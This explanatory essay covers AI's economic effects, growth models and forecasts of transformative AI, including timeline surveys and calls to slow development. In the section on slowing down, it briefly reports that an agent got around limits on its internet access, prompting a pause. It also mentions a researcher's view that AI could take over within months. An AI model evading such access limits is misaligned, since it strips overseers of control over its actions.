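Software developers adopted AI early, so their industry shows what happens after the first delays are over. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and used Microsoft's records to see when each started using an AI tool. They compared each new user with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because many developers who now appear not to use AI have tools that the records miss.

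The table shows how much activity rose at each stage, from writing code to publishing a finished version.

| Stage | Activity with AI tools, as a multiple of activity without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%, but the commit figure includes the newest agents, which work unsupervised, and the release figure does not. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the study calculated no effect on releases for these agents because they cannot publish software themselves. Without them, commits rose by 140%, still far more than the rise in releases.

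Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the people who still have to review the code, test it and decide what to publish. They also found that since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen in three of four large app marketplaces and changed little in the other. But the total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown in any of the four. Either the extra apps are not very good, or people need more time to find them.

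These data may miss some gains. The study barely covers software that companies write for their own use, and its only measures of quality are ratings and downloads. Developers also chose when to adopt AI, perhaps just as they were starting something new, so AI may not have caused all of the measured increase. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by running the same comparison on coding tools without AI. Even so, a 30% increase in an adopter's releases is large compared with the growth of an economy that expands 2% a year.

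### Weak links

Economists call tasks that hold back everything else weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest one. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what this means for a whole economy. Suppose AI can do certain tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost, and that these tasks account for a share s of all spending. If everything else stays the same, output is multiplied by:

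(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which again has to be below 1. With s = 10% and σ = 0.5, output rises by a factor of 1 / 0.9, or about 11%. At this value of σ, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law, with shares of spending in place of shares of time.

| Share of spending that becomes free | Output if σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
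| 2% (about the size of the software industry) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 10% | 1.05 times | 1.11 times | 1.37 times |
| 33% (half of all pay, as a guess at work done on computers) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Free and unlimited software would thus make the United States only 1–6% richer. Free cognitive work of every kind would make it about a fifth richer at σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. Their best evidence for a low σ comes from computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If businesses could easily replace other inputs with computing, that share would have risen as computing became cheaper. Demirer and colleagues' σ for software development is also low, at 0.25.

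The formula leaves out an important gain, which comes from people moving to other work when their tasks are automated. If people did all the work in an economy and could switch jobs freely, automating 10% of it would raise output by 23% at σ = 0.5, because the displaced workers would help with the other 90%. The size of this extra gain in practice depends on whether workers such as programmers can become nurses or electricians.

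### Slow acceleration in a model of the future

Jones and Tonetti then let automation spread over time. Machines in their model improve faster than people at any given task, so firms gradually hand them more tasks. This produces more output and more ideas, which improve the machines further. They ran two main versions, based on how fast automation advanced in the past.

In the first version, AI continues the historical pattern of American business as a whole. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13% richer than if growth had stayed at 2%. In the second version, every industry automates as fast as the computer industry has. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 if machines eventually do everything. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth in both versions eventually falls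 back to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

The model's historical data are weaker than its equations. No one has recorded which tasks firms automated in which year, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated them at different dates. They call this measurement "heroic". In their main estimate, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people across American business. If automation advanced half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

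In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that growth can accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. He still thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, as quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

### The case for explosive growth

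Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy and *Explosive growth from AI automation*, by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023), assume AI that can replace people in nearly all tasks. The economy could then manufacture more workers. Today, if capital earns a third of income, doubling the number of machines without adding workers raises output by only about 26%, because each worker has more machines than they can use well. If machines did all the work, doubling their number would double output.

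Growth could then be very fast even without new ideas. Suppose a system that replaces one worker costs $100,000 to build and produces $60,000 of output a year, and its owners spend half of that on building more systems. The number of systems then grows 30% a year, ignoring wear. Some of the new systems would also do research, making later systems cheaper or more productive, so the growth rate would rise. This would restore the old link between output and the supply of ideas.

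Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections and thought that most of them were unlikely to decide the matter. They still concluded that explosive growth was plausible rather than assured, and left several questions open:

- Governments may restrict AI or the building of data centres, power stations and factories.
- Production needs land, energy and minerals, and new mines and power lines take years to build.
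- AI may take over work slowly, so that the gains arrive over many decades instead of in a burst.

Critics add that people may insist on human carers, teachers or athletes even if machines could do those jobs. As everything else got cheaper, these jobs would take up a growing share of spending and slow measured growth.

### How soon could machines do the last tasks?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to weak links, which economists treat as a serious limit on growth. But the two sides' models have a lot in common. Growth also explodes in both versions of Jones and Tonetti's model if machines come to do every task, and the case for explosive growth fails if AI stops well short of that. The two sides differ mainly over how soon, if ever, AI and robots will be able to do the last tasks that now need people. For example,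 Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), thinks automation will come earlier and so expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, about three times the rate in Jones and Tonetti's faster version.

Jones and Tonetti list work that may take decades to automate, including rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Progress on coding benchmarks is weak evidence of progress on these tasks. Faster AI research might lead to robots that can do them, but someone would still have to build the robots in large numbers.

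The share of income that goes to workers may offer an early clue, since it would fall towards zero if machines came to do everything but eventually rise if some tasks always needed people. Labour's share of American business output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. AI is probably not the main cause, because most firms still use it little or not at all. Growth figures may help even less. In Jones and Tonetti's slower version, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years whether or not machines eventually do all the work.

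## When do forecasters expect transformative AI, and what pace do they assume?

Recent forecasts range from 2027, when the AI Futures Project now expects AI to take over AI research, to 2098, when AI researchers surveyed in late 2024 expected every occupation to be automated. Much of this gap exists because the two events are very different. Forecasts of similar events differ mostly because some forecasters expect the fast progress since 2024 to continue or speed up, while others expect it to slow down.

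### How much the date depends on the pace

Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of about 16 hours in spring 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long, so AI would reach year-long tasks after about seven more doublings. The table shows when that would happen at different paces, counting from April 2026.

| Doubling time | Time for seven doublings | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR's estimate since 2024) | 20 months | December 2027 |
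| 4 months | 28 months | August 2028 |
| 207 days (close to METR's first estimate) | 4 years | Spring 2030 |
| 207 days at first, each doubling 10% shorter | 3 years | Spring 2029 |

The forecast date also depends on the time horizon AI would need to replace a researcher, which no one knows. If it were ten working years instead of one, the date would be ten months later if the horizon doubles every 89 days, and almost two years later if it doubles every 207 days.

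The starting point depends on the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons are about 20 times longer on software engineering tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. On typical tasks inside AI companies, they are two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. If this second gap stays constant, it delays the forecast date by less than five months, assuming time horizons double every 89 days. Redwood Research sees no sign that the gap is growing rapidly, but Naam argues that the gap between forecasts and real work widens every month. If he is right, the doubling time for real work is longer than METR's chart implies, and the forecast date could be years too early.

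Shortages of power, memory or money could also slow the trend, and AI's help with research could speed it up. Correctly predicting when AI will be able to do year-long tasks would not establish when transformative AI will arrive, because METR's tasks are tidier than most work.

### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027, in April 2025. Its lead author, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, thought 2027 was the single most likely year. But Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that his median had already moved to 2028, and that other contributors had later medians. (The most likely year can come before the median because a forecast can be wrong by decades in one direction but only by a few years in the other.)

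The group's forecast dates have since moved later, then earlier. In December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is AI so good at programming that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. The April forecast assumed that time horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months.

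Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways of estimating how much effective compute an automated coder would need. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other, their favourite, uses coding uplift, or how many times faster engineers work with AI. They assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, which gives a simple formula:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

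Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the uplift needed at 20 and the doubling time at 5 months. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. If current uplift were only 1.2, near the top of what METR found in its February data, the date would move back to spring 2029.

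The full model gave similar dates with all three methods. Lifland and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging, but all three methods extend trends from the same few years and largely the same companies. The researchers' overall forecasts for an automated coder, made in August, still differed widely.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
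| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

### Revisions since METR's report

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. The term roughly means that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled led them to revise their forecasts within days. Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had previously been about 2030.

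The group used several methods:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which experiments to run, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff report gives mid-2028.
- The group's full model gives February 2027 if it keeps only the simulations in which AI has already made progress 1.7 times as fast, the figure that METR's estimates imply.

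The first three methods do not assume that AI will speed up research any further, so a date in 2027 depends on Anthropic's recent pace being real and lasting, not on a runaway feedback loop. The methods are also less independent than they look, because most of them rely on Anthropic's data.

The February 2027 date is the least convincing. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November, so the new date comes from a small and unusual share of the simulations. A model that gave such a low probability to what happened may also be wrong about the future, and Lifland and colleagues could not determine why it had failed. They also published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

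Others moved in the same direction but not always as far. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 and no one had tried to slow down. He reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

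### What larger groups expect

The main surveys and forecasting platforms give later dates, but their latest available figures all predate METR's report.

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its newest results, published in September 2026, come from answers given in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses from researchers who had published at six leading venues. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

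When respondents were asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2098. The two dates should be close together, since an occupation consists of tasks. The 56-year gap suggests that many answers depend more on the question's wording than on a settled view of how fast AI is improving. About 10% of those invited replied, and the sample probably underrepresents the leading AI companies, which now publish less.

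*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its panel in April and May 2026. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records of predicting world events. To count as general AI in the survey, a system had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is not mainly physical. Assuming such AI arrives before 2100, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. The panel's median estimate of the chance that it arrives before 2100 was 80%. Together with the experts' date, this gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so the experts' unconditional 50% date would be after 2050.

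A 2050 date is hard to reconcile with the recent pace of progress unless that pace slows sharply or the last occupations are much harder to automate than benchmarks suggest. Even if the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles only every 207 days, AI would reach year-long tasks twenty years before 2050. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its own median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

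Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has two main questions on when general AI will arrive. The first is about a "weakly general" system, which has to pass a set of text, exam and video-game tests. The second is about a system that has to meet harder standards and also control a robot that can assemble a model car. In July 2026, the median date was August 2028 for the first and October 2032 for the second. According to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026), the forecast for general AI was 2033 early in the year, so it had hardly moved by July.

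| Source | Who answered, and when | Event | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Three forecasters, August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 to January 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | The update's authors, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| Metaculus | About 1,800 forecasters, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | About 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 | General AI, including robotics | October 2032 |
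| AI Impacts | AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel, April–May 2026 | AI better than top professionals at all mainly non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | AI researchers, December 2024 | Every occupation automatable | 2098 |

A newer but much smaller survey shows how much definitions still differ. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The survey defined general AI as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it was not trained for. About 22% thought such a system already existed, and another 24% expected one within two years, but 52% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

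Most of these forecasts concern what AI will be able to do, and its effect on the economy could come much later. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He gives only a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within ten years of gaining that ability. Someone who shares both estimates could expect the technology in the mid-2030s and the economic transformation in the 2040s.

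### How well have past forecasts done?

Most forecasters underestimated AI progress over the last 18 months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with results and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts were more accurate but also expected slower progress than occurred.

Todd predicted faster progress than most forecasters but still underestimated it. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the two companies had passed $100 billion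 by July.

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. AI Impacts' respondents expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may take years to confirm it. In late November, Mowshowitz reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved another, the Riemann Hypothesis, and that Anthropic had shortened the formal proof to 76,000 lines of Lean.

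Todd says he went wrong partly because he could not tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and new trends. He also assumed benchmark scores would rise linearly, although going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

Forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but did better on the economy. Most correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now. Their benchmark errors are therefore not a reason to shift every AI forecast earlier by the same amount.

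Well-known predictions by AI leaders have tended to be too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five predictions by September, and only one, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. The ledger covers the most prominent claims, so it probably contains more overstatements than a representative sample would.

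Some of these predictions were late rather than wrong. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. At his own company, it passed that level by November 2026. Todd's rule of thumb is that what AI company leaders promise in six months takes six to 18 months. Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 can soon be checked too. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* interprets "powerful AI" as AI that could do virtually all AI research, and most other scientific research that people can do remotely.

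*AI 2027* has done well by comparison, though its authors graded it themselves. An early review found that progress was at 65% of the scenario's pace. Second Thoughts objected that this average relied heavily on benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while AI's help to developers was at only 17% of the predicted level. In August, the authors raised the overall grade to 70–90%. At that pace, an event 30 months into the scenario would take between 33 and 43 months. In November, they concluded from METR's report that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. That would be a large reversal for the measure that had been furthest behind, but it is based on only one company and an estimate that could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

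Sceptics have also been quick to claim they were right. When Kokotajlo pushed back his forecast in November 2025, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that general AI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. A year later, Kokotajlo was again predicting 2027, and neither his deadline nor Marcus's has passed.

### Slowing down on purpose

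The forecasters who give the earliest dates assume that no one deliberately slows AI development. The AI Futures Project assumes in its August forecasts that companies go as fast as technically feasible, and in its November forecasts that there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. AI Impacts asks researchers to suppose that science continues without major disruption. Metaculus asks when general AI will actually arrive, so its forecasters should already have allowed for a slowdown.

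A two-month pause in training delays the date by at most two months, since researchers can keep planning during it. Permanently halving the pace would instead double the remaining time, from the 20 months in the first table to 40.

AI companies paused some work in 2026, but only briefly. In August, OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access. It shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but by late November it had released Astra 6.2. METR's measurements at Anthropic run through October and still show progress at nearly twice the earlier rate.

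Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics, quoted in Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, thinks safety is becoming a more direct constraint on developing leading models. If so, safety incidents could delay progress even without an agreement to slow down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called for a deliberate slowdown. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes him urging companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it.

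In a second essay, Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and give outside evaluators access similar to what employees have. These rules could delay a dangerous model, but they do not limit the overall pace of AI development. He still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. He also believes that companies can build AI safely, and promises that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer do so.

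Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes this, or how Anthropic would recognise that it was time to stop. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included China and every other relevant party, because opposing even that would mean the fear of losing a race is not his real objection.

Another critic, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks pacing doesn't go far enough. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, he thinks companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate and could stop on their own. The usual reply is that a company that stops alone gives up its lead to less careful rivals. The time gained by pausing alone depends on how far behind those rivals are. If they are six months behind and keep working at the same pace, one of them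 will take the lead after six months and start advancing the frontier again.
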